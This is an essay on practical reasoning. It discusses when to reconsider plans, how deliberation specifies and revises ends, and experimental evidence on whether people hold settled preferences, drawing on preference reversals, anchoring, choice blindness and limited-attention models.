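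Someone who sticks to a plan when reconsidering would have led to a better outcome is harder to defend. Bratman, as quoted by Cariani, answers that not reconsidering is rational if it comes from habits of reconsidering that are reasonable for the person to have. This resembles the defence of Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter when it makes an error. An opponent can object that a good habit does not make every act that comes from it rational. The objection is strong when the man can see at a glance that the fast road is clear, but a good habit of reconsidering would make him respond to that. When he can't see it, he can't tell that this is one of the occasions when following his habit will lead to a worse outcome.

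### Commitment after a new possibility comes to mind

An override mechanism can't cover a possibility the agent has never considered. It can still respond to surprise, for instance by reopening a plan whenever something happens that she had assumed was impossible. She then has to decide how much of her old commitment to keep. This is difficult when the commitment was meant to influence other people, because they may take advantage of her willingness to give it up.

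The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* examines this problem because advanced AI systems might rush to commit before their rivals do, and so before they have thought of everything relevant. An updateless agent follows the policy that would have been best to commit to at the outset, even if later observations make another action look better.

Alice is driving straight towards another driver, who can predict her policy perfectly and moves first. If he swerves and she keeps going, she loses nothing. If he keeps going and she swerves, she loses 1, and if neither swerves, she loses 10. Never swerving seems to be the best policy, because he will predict it and swerve. But he keeps going, and it occurs to Alice only then that some drivers never swerve, whatever they predict.

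A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility, keeps going and crashes. An open-minded one asks what probability c she should have given such reckless drivers at the start, if she had thought of them, and which policy would then have been best. Never swerving loses 10c on average, because she crashes only into reckless drivers. Swerving whenever the other driver keeps going always loses 1, because an ordinary driver predicts it and keeps going too. She should swerve if c is greater than 1/10. At c = 0.05, never swerving would lose only 0.5 on average, so an updateless Alice would keep going even now, when swerving would certainly save her 9.

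If c is 0.2, an ordinary driver can exploit Alice's open mind. He keeps going because he predicts that this will make her think of reckless drivers and swerve. She then loses 1 instead of nothing. She could protect herself by refusing to revise her policy whenever revising it would let her be exploited, but then she would crash into every reckless driver. The Center on Long-Term Risk shows that no policy can always avoid both problems, and prefers to let Alice be exploited sometimes. That seems right if she trusts her new estimate of c, since by that estimate she would lose twice as much on average if she never swerved.

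But the result depends on c, and the Center leaves open how she should choose it. She would get ½ if she treated both kinds of driver as equally likely, but might get much less if she considered how many reckless drivers survive. Reverse Bayesianism doesn't help her choose c, because it only preserves the ratios between the probabilities of old possibilities.

Most plans are easier to revise, because nobody else is trying to predict them. If it occurs to the woman on Thursday that her new employer might soon move abroad, she can ask whether the interview is still worth the journey, regardless of what she should have decided on Monday. But if she has found since Monday that she cares less about her career than she thought, she also has to decide which of her values to judge the plan by. The Center lists whether agents should be open-minded about their values among its unsolved problems.

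## Forming and revising ends during deliberation

Many people start with an end so vague that they can't tell what would count as a step towards it, or with one they would drop if they knew what achieving it was like. Several philosophers conclude that deliberation has to shape ends as well as find means to them. They reject the view that reasoning only selects means to ends set by some non-rational process, a view that a description of Richardson's *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994) calls a common assumption.

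### From a vague end to one that someone can act on

In the 1970s and 1980s, French government bodies and the company Matra Transport invested about half a billion francs in Aramis, a guided transport system. A passenger would enter a destination and travel there with no changes or stops on the way. Millgram (2008) points out in *Specificationism* that a commuter stuck in traffic might want to build this at once, but nobody could ask suppliers to bid on a part until the designers had finished deciding what they wanted.

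Philosophers call this kind of thinking specification. Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about what is "toward the end" and not about the end itself, since a doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. Aurel Kolnai contradicted him in the title of a 1962 paper, "Deliberation Is of Ends". Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (first published in 1975), argued instead that Aristotle's phrase covers two relations. Some things are means that cause an end, as a cloak keeps its wearer warm. Others are constituents of an end, so having them counts as achieving all or part of it, as good conversation is part of a good dinner party. Deliberating about what is "toward" an end can therefore include working out what the end consists in.

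Suppose a mother wants a good education for her daughter. She first takes this to mean high exam marks, so she compares schools' results and thinks about hiring a tutor. Then she hears of a school with superb marks where most pupils have stopped reading for pleasure by age twelve. Since that is not what she wanted, she changes her account of a good education to "reads and reasons well, and likes learning enough to carry on when nobody makes her". She now has other things to do, such as sitting in on lessons and asking older pupils what they read. The tutor would be a causal means to high marks, but liking to learn is a constituent of the education she wants.

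Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, distinguishes specifying an end from both deduction and means-end reasoning. Under the conditions he set out in a 1990 paper, roughly, the more specific end must add relevant detail about what, when, how or for whom, and whatever satisfies it must also satisfy the original end. The mother can't deduce the love of learning from "my daughter should have a good education", because the original end doesn't mention it. Richardson also doesn't treat the ends people start with as strict universal rules. The mother can hold that children should go to school with their friends without believing that this applies to every child and every school.

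High marks failed the test because a school could provide them without providing a good education. The test doesn't always produce an answer. Suppose the mother has narrowed her choice to two schools, one strong in music and languages and the other in science and sport. As far as she can tell, her daughter would learn to think well and enjoy learning at either. Her original end leaves the choice open, and philosophers disagree about what she is doing when she chooses.

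### Learning what matters from experience

Someone who specifies an end keeps it and adds detail to it. People also find new ends and give up old ones, which is the subject of Elijah Millgram's *Practical Induction* (1997). In the interview *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*, Millgram explains that adults learn what matters through disappointments and pleasant surprises, and generalise from them. In practical induction, someone who has found several evenings of amateur theatre rewarding concludes that amateur theatre is worth her time, much as someone who has seen many swans forms a general belief about swans.

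Millgram uses his own career as an example. He went into philosophy expecting to solve problems that would stay solved, so that others could build on the solutions. He found that published results mostly give other philosophers something to dismantle. But he also found that trying to establish results, and dismantling other people's, greatly improved his understanding, and that this was worth doing. If his reasoning had only served his original end, learning that he could not achieve it would have been a reason to leave philosophy.

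People can also run such tests before they commit. Millgram suggests picking out the parts of a large goal that are likely to disappoint and trying those first. Someone who dreams of opening a restaurant could work weekend shifts in a kitchen to find out whether she hates the heat and the hours before she signs a lease. His doctoral dissertation, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning*, discusses attending to pleasure as a way of telling which things are desirable in themselves. Like other kinds of induction, this method is fallible. Pleasure can mislead people, as it does with slot machines, and one dull concert is poor evidence against the value of music.

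Millgram thinks limited agents like us need this kind of reasoning because our circumstances change. Winter comes every year, so a migrating bird can get by with an inbuilt desire to fly south when the days shorten. A person may train as a chemist and end up organising a factory floor, and natural selection could not have equipped her with the goals of either job. This is a good argument that people must acquire new ends somehow, but a weaker one that they acquire them by reasoning, because a new employee could also pick up her colleagues' goals by imitation.

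### Acting for a value one does not yet grasp

Some things take years to appreciate, and a person needs a reason to start before she has the experience to appreciate them. Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people in this position. Katsafanas's *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* (2019) retells her main example with two students in a music class, Brad and Jane. Both want a good grade. Brad doesn't mind whether he comes to appreciate music, but Jane would refuse any method of getting the grade that didn't also help her to value music for its own sake. She doesn't yet value it that way. She can't say to her own satisfaction what she hopes to get from the class, and she may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony.

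Callard argues that the usual kinds of reason don't fit Jane. If she were listening only for the grade, she would be no different from Brad, and if she already loved music, she wouldn't need the chocolate. In Callard's view, Jane's weak desire for music could explain attempts to satisfy that desire, but not an attempt to strengthen it. She concludes that Jane acts on a "proleptic" reason, which combines what appeals to Jane now with a value she hopes to appreciate later. Jane knows her present idea of that value is not quite right.

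On this view, people approach even a transformative experience gradually. Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard’s “Aspiration”*, describes how people who are thinking of having children spend time with other people's children and try to imagine being parents long before they decide.

Katsafanas doubts that any of this requires a new kind of reason. He once detested running but wanted to enjoy it, because it got him outdoors, cleared his mind and gave him a challenge. As he kept at it, running became easier and he noticed more to like, until he loved it for its own sake. At every stage he had enough ordinary reasons to run. He also denies that there is anything special about reasons that combine instead of adding up. A good athlete wants both to win and to face strong opponents, so he wouldn't be satisfied with beating children, or with making life difficult by putting rocks in his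 socks. We don't need a special theory to explain why he looks for opponents he can only just beat.

Katsafanas seems right about Jane's effort, particularly if she already gets some enjoyment from music. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, another critical review, objects that Callard's agents respect their pursuits intellectually but have no desire to engage in them, which is not how most music students feel. But Katsafanas set out to acquire a desire he lacked, and he succeeded. His example counts against proleptic reasons but supports the idea that people can deliberately change their ends.

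Another difficulty, which Thomason raises, is that an aspirant who can't distinguish trying from pretending will find it hard to judge her own progress. Someone who takes up yoga may not know whether she feels relaxed or is only telling herself so, especially if her friends admire people who do yoga. Looking back may not help either, since a person who exercises early because she has no other free hour may become a morning person, and value being one, without ever having aspired to it.

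### Preferences that depend on properties

In "Decision Theory and Folk Psychology" (1991), Philip Pettit argued that people desire options for the properties they take them to have. A formal version comes from Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*. They represent an agent by a set M of properties that currently motivate her, and by a "weighing relation" that ranks combinations of properties. She finds option x at least as good as option y when the motivating properties of x rank at least as high as those of y:

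x ≽ y given M, if and only if {properties in M that x has} ≥ {properties in M that y has}

In one of their examples, a woman is choosing between a chocolate cake, which is sweet but unhealthy, and an oat cake, which is healthy but not sweet. Her weighing relation ranks "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy", then "sweet", and then neither.

| What motivates her | How the chocolate cake counts | How the oat cake counts | Her choice |
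|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetness only | sweet | neither | chocolate cake |
| Sweetness and health | sweet | healthy | oat cake |

Her preference reverses when she attends to one more property, although the weight she gives each property has not changed. She may have known from the start that the chocolate cake was unhealthy, but that fact played no part in her choice until she attended to it.

Dietrich and List prove that preferences have this structure if two conditions hold. The agent must be indifferent between options that have the same motivating properties, and her preference between two options must not change when she starts to care about a property that neither has. (The proof also requires that if two sets of properties could each motivate her, the properties they share could do so alone.) They choose not to require that her preference stay the same when she starts to care about a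 property that both options have. That requirement would rule out people like Pollock's diner, who might choose a pickle with her ice cream while thinking only about pickles, and change her mind once she thinks about the ice cream.

If theorists could pick any properties as the motivating ones, the model could fit almost any behaviour, so it needs further assumptions before anyone can test it. For example, if at most three properties can motivate a person at once, she can sort her options into at most 2³ = 8 grades, and someone who reliably distinguished nine would prove the assumption wrong. Schwarz observes that decision analysts already have a similar tool, multi-attribute utility theory, which represents each option as a list of its relevant properties. Dietrich and List add that the list can change with the context. After having gallstones, someone may start to choose food for its effect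 on her health and stop caring how rich it tastes.

Dietrich and List's model does not determine which properties an agent ought to attend to. It can represent various answers, such as counting only what affects the agent herself or counting everyone's welfare, but the choice among them has to come from some other theory. The model also keeps the weighing relation fixed, so it suits someone who has overlooked her health better than someone who has thought about it constantly and comes to believe she has been giving it too much weight.

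### What a bare preference leaves out

If the mother prefers one teacher to another because he is kinder, her preference doesn't record that reason, so somebody who knew only her ranking could not tell whether she would like a third teacher who is kind but disorganised. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make this objection to AI systems that learn what people value from their choices. They call preference a "thin" concept because it conveys only that one option is in some way better than another, whereas "thick" concepts such as "kind" and "fair" also describe what they evaluate.

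Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that adding kindness to the list of an option's properties is not enough, because such concepts are seldom directly observable. To judge whether an action was helpful, for instance, we have to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to doing it. Telling a pupil that his essay is bad can be kind or cruel, depending on what he needs and how the teacher says it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a choice in stages, where a person evaluates the options under each concept, combines the evaluations as far as she can, and then decides.

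*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) goes further and calls for "thick models of value", which would also represent how values support one another. A preference ordering can't represent the fact that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible. If a man puts his career before his family, his ranking is the same whether he is ambitious or is giving in to social pressure. And if we describe societies only by their preferences, the rejection of slavery looks like an arbitrary change of taste. Researchers can't avoid thick concepts by asking people for more comparisons. To find out whether someone values integrity, they must ask about things like keeping promises under pressure, and they need to know what integrity is to choose those questions.

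The loss of content is real, and much like the loss Thoma found in the child who swaps one card for another "because I preferred it". The remedy is less certain. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. They want such models to separate values from passing fads and addictions, but that requires a judgement about which is which. Two parents who both care about fairness may disagree about whether a lottery for school places is fair. A model that represents the concept of fairness could help them state their disagreement, but they would still have to resolve it.

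### The Humean reply

Followers of Hume can describe all these cases without any change of ends. The mother always wanted a good education for her daughter and only learned what one consists of. Millgram wanted absorbing intellectual work and learned that philosophy provides it in a way he had not expected. Jane wants to be like people she respects, and they value music. In each case, the person already has the underlying desire and acquires new beliefs about the means to that end or about its constituents.

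According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998), Bernard Williams held that reason can motivate a person only if it connects with some motivation she already has. But he counted it as deliberation when someone who wants entertainment decides what would make an entertaining evening. Richardson accepts a general form of the same restriction on reasons and says that he therefore can't dismiss his Humean opponent. Both can accept that deliberation starts from existing desires, but they disagree about whether those desires, together with true beliefs, determine its outcome.

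Richardson imagines this opponent granting that people deliberate about ends but calling the result "a purely verbal victory", because the deliberation might not be rational. The same complaint applies to some versions of the Humean reply. An underlying desire for "whatever education is good" would have fitted any conclusion the mother reached, so it can't explain why she chose a love of learning over exam marks.

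Dietrich and List consider a formal version of the reply. A theorist could describe outcomes in such detail that the agent's preferences over them never change, and treat her original options as gambles on those outcomes. Every change of mind would then be a response to new information about what an option is likely to lead to. They give several reasons why this does not work in general:

- She would need to have given some probability beforehand to everything she later takes into account, so she could not have been unaware of any of it.
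- She would have no need to guard against her own future preferences. Yet a man who is fighting an addiction to alcohol may stay out of a bar because he expects the sight of wine to reverse his present preference for not drinking.
- Information of this kind rules out possibilities for good, so it can't easily explain someone who switches back and forth as the context changes.

Dietrich and List add that the agent would need beliefs and preferences about an implausibly large number of outcomes. They think a more promising way to keep preferences stable is to say that she always ranks options as she perceives them, and that the context changes her perception. The woman in the cake shop would then have one lasting preference for "healthy" over "sweet". They leave it to psychologists to decide between this description and their own.

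The drinker's example shows that not every change of preference is a change of belief, but a Humean can accept this. He can say that the sight of wine causes a craving without any reasoning, and that reasoning itself changes only beliefs. To answer him, one must show that a person acquired a new end by reasoning, not just that she acquired one.

### Evidence that could separate the two accounts

If the mother had an older desire, it should have shown itself in other ways. She would probably have disliked the school with superb marks and bored pupils if someone had described it to her a year earlier. She may also have been buying her daughter stories instead of practice papers. The Humean account fits this part of her deliberation well.

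The Humean account fits less well when a mother choosing a school must decide between music and science. Two mothers with the same desires and information might choose differently, and a year later neither might be willing to swap. A Humean who explains this by a difference in their original desires should be able to identify that difference before they choose. If he can identify it only afterwards, his account is unfalsifiable. He could say instead that each mother simply picked a school and grew attached to it. That may often be true, but he then concedes that an end has changed and denies only that reasoning changed it.

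We can also ask what would happen if the older desires were satisfied in another way. Suppose that Katsafanas took up cycling and found that it got him outdoors, cleared his mind and challenged him as much as running did. If he didn't miss running, he had wanted to run only to satisfy those desires. If he did miss it, he had come to want running for its own sake, and his older desires explain only why he began.

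Whether reasoning produced a new desire is harder to establish. One sign would be that the desire responds to what the person notices about its object. If chocolate alone had conditioned Jane to enjoy symphonies, it could presumably have conditioned her to enjoy the sound of a vacuum cleaner. But she may like a movement more when she hears the opening theme return in a different key, and reconsider when she learns that she misheard it, which looks like learning. The Humean can still answer that she always liked patterns and has now discovered some in music, but he then needs independent evidence that she always liked them. Philosophers have mostly argued about invented cases and their own lives, so neither side has much evidence that would settle the question.

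### Whether revision is arbitrary

If the mother's original end doesn't settle which school to choose, her decision may seem arbitrary. In his doctoral dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, Richardson asked how someone can avoid specifying an end arbitrarily, and noted that her other ends bear on the question. He later answered that one specification is better than another if it makes her ends fit together and support one another more fully, in a way she can accept on reflection.

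Suppose the mother also wants her daughter to be able to talk to her grandparents, who speak only Portuguese, and wants the family to spend Saturdays together. The school that is strong in languages teaches Portuguese, while the other holds its matches on Saturdays. She now has a reason to think of a good education for her daughter as one that includes languages, although this reason doesn't come from a single, fixed standard. If her daughter comes to hate the school, she can reconsider any of these ends, including spending Saturdays together.

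She could also have made her ends consistent by deciding that Saturdays don't matter and that the grandparents can learn English. A person can often make their ends more coherent by giving up those that conflict with the rest, and someone who cares only about money has very coherent ends. Richardson's requirement that she accept the result on reflection rules out some of these solutions, but only if she still cares about what she would be giving up. *Practical Reasoning Through Coherent Goal Specification*, a dissertation sympathetic to the approach, argues that philosophers use "coherence" in several ways and seldom explain what they mean by it.

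Once coherence is defined precisely, limited computing power becomes a problem again. Paul Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt (1998) defined coherence as accepting and rejecting items so as to satisfy as many constraints between them as possible, with more important constraints counting for more. They proved that this problem is intractable in general, and even twenty possible ends give over a million combinations to compare. A limited agent can instead look for a change that improves the fit between the ends she already has, much as Pollock's agent improves her master plan. This is manageable, but the ends she settles on may depend on which ends she started with and which conflict she noticed first.

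A person's ends can be coherent and still have faults, some of which experience can correct. A woman may have arranged her friendships, home and spare time around her career so that none of her ends conflict, and then find that success bores her. She could not have learned this by examining her plans. She may still misinterpret the boredom, since she could be tired or depressed, and she will have to judge what it means partly by what else she cares about.

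The Humean cannot easily demand a fixed standard for revising ends, because he thinks that nothing supports a person's most basic desires either. If revising an end is arbitrary without a standard beyond all one's ends, then keeping an end without such a standard is just as arbitrary.

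## Do people have settled preferences before they choose?

When the mother picks one of two schools, she may be acting on a preference she already had or forming one as she decides. Psychologists and economists have run experiments on this question, typically by asking people about the same options in different ways and checking whether the answers agree. A settled preference exists before anyone asks about it, so it should stay the same when the question changes. A preference formed while answering may depend on what the question draws attention to.

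Theorists who treat preferences as mental states that cause choices need people to have settled preferences before they choose. Full-information accounts need a fully informed person's wishes to stay the same however she is questioned, because otherwise there would be no single answer to what she would want. Theorists who take preferences to be patterns of choice don't need a prior state of mind, but they do need the pattern to hold across different ways of asking.

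### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people to choose between two bets and later to put a price on each. One pair looked like this:

- The safer bet: a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1.
- The riskier bet: a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2.

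On average the safer bet pays $3.95 and the riskier one $3.94. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet, but prices it at $4 and the riskier one at $6. If these prices reflect her preferences, she prefers the riskier bet, which contradicts her choice.

The three experiments involved 261 male undergraduates. In the first, 127 of the 173 participants reversed their preference every time they chose the safer bet, later putting a higher price on the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation was that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win, here $16, and adjusting it downwards for the odds and the possible loss. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the size of the prize matters less. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports that the two researchers later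 found reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this work as applied to economics. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they tested whether people reversed their preferences because they had no money at stake, misunderstood the task or inflated their prices out of a habit of bargaining. To encourage honest prices, they had each seller name her lowest price for a bet before the experimenter drew an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells at the offer. Otherwise she plays the bet, so naming too high a price can only lose her a good sale. Yet when people chose the safer bet, they priced the riskier one higher 56 per cent of the time without real payoffs and 70 per cent of the time with them. Collins and James (2015) confirm that the reversals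 survived all of Grether and Plott's changes to the method.

A defender of settled preferences can reply that people did prefer the safer bet but priced the other one badly. In 1990, Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found some support for this by also asking people to choose between each bet and a fixed sum of money. Only about a tenth of the reversals involved cyclical choices, while about two thirds came purely from pricing the riskier bet too high compared with what people chose when offered cash. On this account preferences stay transitive in most cases, but only if choices are a better guide to preference than prices. The experiments don't show this, since choices may be biased too.

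### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

The bets were unfamiliar, so people may have had no price in mind. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) also used familiar products. In the first experiment, 55 business students looked at six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. They wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would pay that much for each product, and then stated the most they would pay for it.

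The 20% of students with the lowest numbers offered an average of about $9 for a cordless trackball and $16 for a cordless keyboard, while the 20% with the highest numbers offered about $26 and $56. Almost everyone offered more for the keyboard, so the students agreed about which was better, but an irrelevant number influenced how much they would pay for either. Ariely and colleagues conclude that such valuations can be orderly enough to give the illusion of stable preferences. MIT Media Lab's *Arbitrary Coherence in Behavioral Economics* describes a person's first decision as an imprint, with preferences malleable before it and largely fixed afterwards.

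In a follow-up, *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, the same researchers asked some students whether they would pay to hear a professor read poetry, and others whether they would listen if paid. The first group then offered to pay, the second demanded payment, and both named larger sums for longer readings. The opening question apparently influenced whether students saw the reading as a treat or a chore.

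Later experiments found weaker effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found little or no effect of random numbers on what people would pay for ordinary goods and lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated one of the original experiments, in which people named a price for listening to an unpleasant noise, and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. The evidence that a first number can fix someone's later valuations is therefore weaker than the original results suggested. The preference reversals are better evidence that people construct preferences as they choose, because many researchers have reproduced them.

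### Defending a choice one did not make

People can also be wrong about what they have just chosen. Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only about 13 per cent of these trials. Even when later reports of suspicion are included, they detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Some explained their choice by pointing to features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

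This phenomenon, called choice blindness, is good evidence that people sometimes invent reasons after the fact, but weaker evidence that they had no preference. Someone may have liked one face slightly more, forgotten it within seconds, and then found something to like in the other. In a later study, however, Johansson and others found that people who had accepted a swapped photograph were more likely to choose that face when they saw the same pair again. Believing that they had preferred it seems to have led them to prefer it. But few people have a stake in which of two strangers is better looking, and the mother would surely notice if her daughter were sent to the wrong school.

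### Objectives that people leave out

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested whether people can list what they want when making more important choices. They asked business students, who had all recently chosen a business school, to write down every objective that mattered in that choice. The students then ticked the objectives relevant to them on a master list of about thirty, and marked which of these matched something they had written. In a third study, students looking for a summer internship did the same for that choice.

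| | Business school, first study | Business school, second study | Internship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants with complete answers | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Relevant objectives ticked | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Of these, already on their own list | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Of these, recognised only on the master list | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

The students had missed more than half of the objectives they later ticked, including many important ones. In the second study, they ranked their objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. Even so, 35 per cent had not listed the objective they ranked first, and 79 per cent had missed at least one of their top five. The internship students had a week to think and a reminder to keep thinking. On a scale of importance from 1 to 9, they rated the objectives they had listed at 7.4 on average and those they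 had missed at 6.8.

The students may have ticked whatever sounded sensible. To check, Bond and colleagues added an extra objective, mentoring other employees, to the list that the internship students rated. It was rated only 2.9, so the students were not calling everything important. But this was a single item, and it appeared only after they had finished ticking. The study also did not separate ends from means, so the number of missed objectives may overstate the number of missed ends. A student who wants a good job might tick "helps me make good networking contacts" only as a way of getting one. Other items, such as enjoying the work or living near family, are more plausibly things people want for their own sake.

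These omissions differ from the woman's failure to think of wind when she took her umbrella, because she had missed a fact about the weather. A student who forgets that she wants to be near her family may know exactly where each internship is, so more research on them wouldn't help. Her decision table could list every possible state of the world and still give the wrong values, because her description of each outcome leaves out something she cares about. Suppose she scores one internship at 30 and another at 26 on the objectives she has in mind, and would score them at 12 and 20 on those she has forgotten. She chooses the first, although the second is better by her own standards, with a total of 46 against 42.

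The results don't clearly favour the view that people construct their preferences when they choose, because the students recognised the missing objectives as their own. The simplest explanation is that they already had these objectives and failed to recall them. If so, people can have settled objectives without a settled ranking of their options, since the ranking depends on which objectives come to mind. This partly supports full-information accounts, on which a ranking based on the complete list of objectives would be better than one based on a partial list.

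In *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) compared several ways of helping people list more of their objectives. Giving people the names of categories helped, as did challenging them to do better while warning them that they had missed something important. Showing them a few sample objectives helped less. People with limited awareness of their own ends can therefore improve their lists without knowing in advance what is missing.

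### Whether experience uncovers preferences

After failing to explain the reversals away, Plott proposed in 1996 that people discover their preferences through practice, an idea he called the "discovered preference hypothesis". People respond impulsively in an unfamiliar situation, but with repeated choices, feedback and real incentives, their behaviour comes to reflect preferences they had all along. If he is right, most experiments on preference construction tested people before they had enough practice to discover their preferences.

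Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, studied how incentives, repetition and feedback affect preference reversals inside and outside markets. When people priced the bets in repeated auctions, their prices became more consistent with their choices, and after five rounds the usual pattern had disappeared. The remaining inconsistencies ran about equally in both directions, as random errors would. This is the best evidence for Plott's hypothesis, because the auctions removed the bias that he and Grether had failed to remove.

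An auction shows people what others will pay. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden argued in 2003 that people who are unsure of their own values may move their bids towards the prices they see, and they found this pattern in repeated auctions. Ariely and colleagues found something similar when people named the payment they wanted for listening to unpleasant noises. People in the same market came to ask for similar amounts, but markets that had started from different numbers did not move towards each other. If people were discovering what they already wanted, the starting number should have stopped mattering. Agreement within one market therefore can't show that experience has revealed preferences people already had.

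### What consistent choices can show

Another argument for settled preferences is that people's choices are often consistent. In "Who Is (More) Rational?" (2014), Syngjoo Choi and colleagues gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 decisions each. In each decision, the participant divided a budget between two accounts, knowing that only one, chosen with equal probability, would pay out. The exchange rate between the accounts changed between decisions.

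The researchers looked for contradictions between people's choices. Suppose someone spends a budget of 100 on bundle A when B would have cost 90, and later spends 100 on B when A would have cost 80. Each choice suggests she prefers what she chose, since she could have had the other and kept some money. Economists measure how serious a contradiction is by how far the budgets would have to shrink to remove it. If both budgets shrink to just under 90, she could no longer have afforded B the first time, so her score is 0.9. Someone with no contradictions scores 1. The Dutch participants averaged 0.88, while simulated people who chose at random averaged about 0.66. Higher scores also went with greater household wealth after the researchers allowed for income and education.

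Knitters were even more consistent. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (Akgün and Gerasimou, 2026) analyses choices that the economist Paola Manzini collected on Ravelry, a social network for people who knit and crochet. In one experiment, 277 people chose a dress pattern from every possible set of two or more of four dresses. Only 24 of the 20,736 possible ways to answer these eleven questions fit a strict ranking, so someone choosing at random would give such answers about once in 860 attempts. Yet 195 people, or 70 per cent, gave answers that fit a strict ranking. In another experiment, with five ponchos and sixteen questions, half of the 336 people did.

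These people were clearly not choosing at random, but they may have formed their rankings when they first saw the dresses. A knitter could decide on the spot that she likes the blue one best and answer the remaining questions to match. One of the Dutch participants could invent the rule "always put the same amount in both accounts" on the first screen, follow it 25 times and score a perfect 1. The students with high social security numbers were also consistent, since they offered more for the better products. A consistency test can show that people kept the same ranking or rule during the test, but researchers need evidence from before the first question to show that people already had it.

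### Options that went unnoticed

Inferring a preference from a choice also assumes that the person noticed what she turned down. If a shopper buys jam rather than honey, she may prefer jam, or she may not have seen the honey. Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay (2012) built a model in which the shopper has a fixed ranking but picks the best of only the options she notices. The main restriction is that removing an option she hadn't noticed doesn't change what she notices.

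In this model, choices reveal a preference only when they are inconsistent in a certain way. Suppose someone chooses jam from jam, honey and marmalade, but chooses marmalade when the honey is removed. Removing the honey changed her choice, so she must have noticed it, and since she still took the jam, she must prefer jam to honey. If her choices had been consistent, they would have revealed no preference, because she might have noticed only the item she took each time.

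Freer and Nosratabadi (2023), in *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention*, applied the limited-attention model to an experiment in which 113 Japanese students chose between ten plans for receiving 2,400 yen in instalments. Each student chose from twenty sets of two to eight plans. The model was consistent with every student's choices, but it recovered no preferences for 63 per cent of the students. This group consisted of the students who had chosen consistently, about a third of the total, and a further 30 per cent whose inconsistencies revealed no preferences under the model.

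To fix this, Freer and Nosratabadi assume that people notice at least two options, and so make at least one comparison. Suppose a student chooses y from y and w, and x from x, y and w. She must have noticed both options in the first choice, so she prefers y to w. In the second, she noticed at least one option besides x, so she prefers x to y or x to w. She prefers x to w in either case, because if she prefers x to y, she also prefers x to anything worse than y. Freer and Nosratabadi also tried higher minimums for the number of options people notice.

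| Options people are assumed to notice | Students whose choices fit | Random choosers who fit | Share of the 45 possible comparisons recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 1 | 100% | 96% | 1% |
| at least 2 | 99% | 46% | 20% |
| at least 3 | 88% | 24% | 35% |
| at least 4 | 69% | 1% | 44% |
| all | 34% | 0% | 63% |

Assuming that people make a single comparison barely worsens the fit and recovers about a third of what assuming full attention would. The assumption seems reasonable for students paid to choose between payment plans. It is less safe for someone half asleep who reaches for the coffee without looking at the tea, and her choices can't show whether she compared the two.

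Akgün and Gerasimou found the same trade-off among the knitters who did not choose consistently. A model of limited attention could explain the choices of 75 of the 82 in the dress experiment and all 167 in the poncho experiment. But it could also explain 37 per cent of random choosers in the dress experiment and all of them in the poncho experiment, where Manzini had not asked people to choose from sets of three. A rival model, in which people eliminate some options by one criterion and then choose among the rest by another, explained only 4 of the 82, but it also fitted only about 1 per cent of random choosers.

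Even when limited attention could explain a person's choices of dress, it could do so in too many ways, on average through 1,932 combinations of a ranking and a pattern of attention. Akgün and Gerasimou cut this to about eight by discarding any combination if another had the same ranking but assumed the person noticed more. They also tested the older idea that people have a ranking and occasionally make mistakes. They usually had to set aside only one or two of a person's choices, and the rest fitted an average of 1.5 rankings. For 68 per cent of the 82 people, the fit was closer than random choice would probably produce.

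This favours a stable ranking with occasional mistakes over more elaborate accounts, at least for dresses. But all these models assume that a fixed ranking underlies the choices. They can help recover a ranking if there is one, but they can't show whether the person had it before the experiment began.

### An experiment that could separate the two accounts

A better test would predict people's preferences before asking about them, and then try to change those preferences. Researchers could use ten unfamiliar teas. They would first predict each person's ranking from what she already buys and how strongly she reacts to bitter or sweet drinks. They would then give her a randomly assigned high or low starting number and ask her, also at random, either to choose between the teas or to name prices for them. Next she would drink each tea at home for several weeks, in a random order and without seeing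 what anyone else would pay. Some months later, the researchers would ask again in a different way, with a list of possible objectives.

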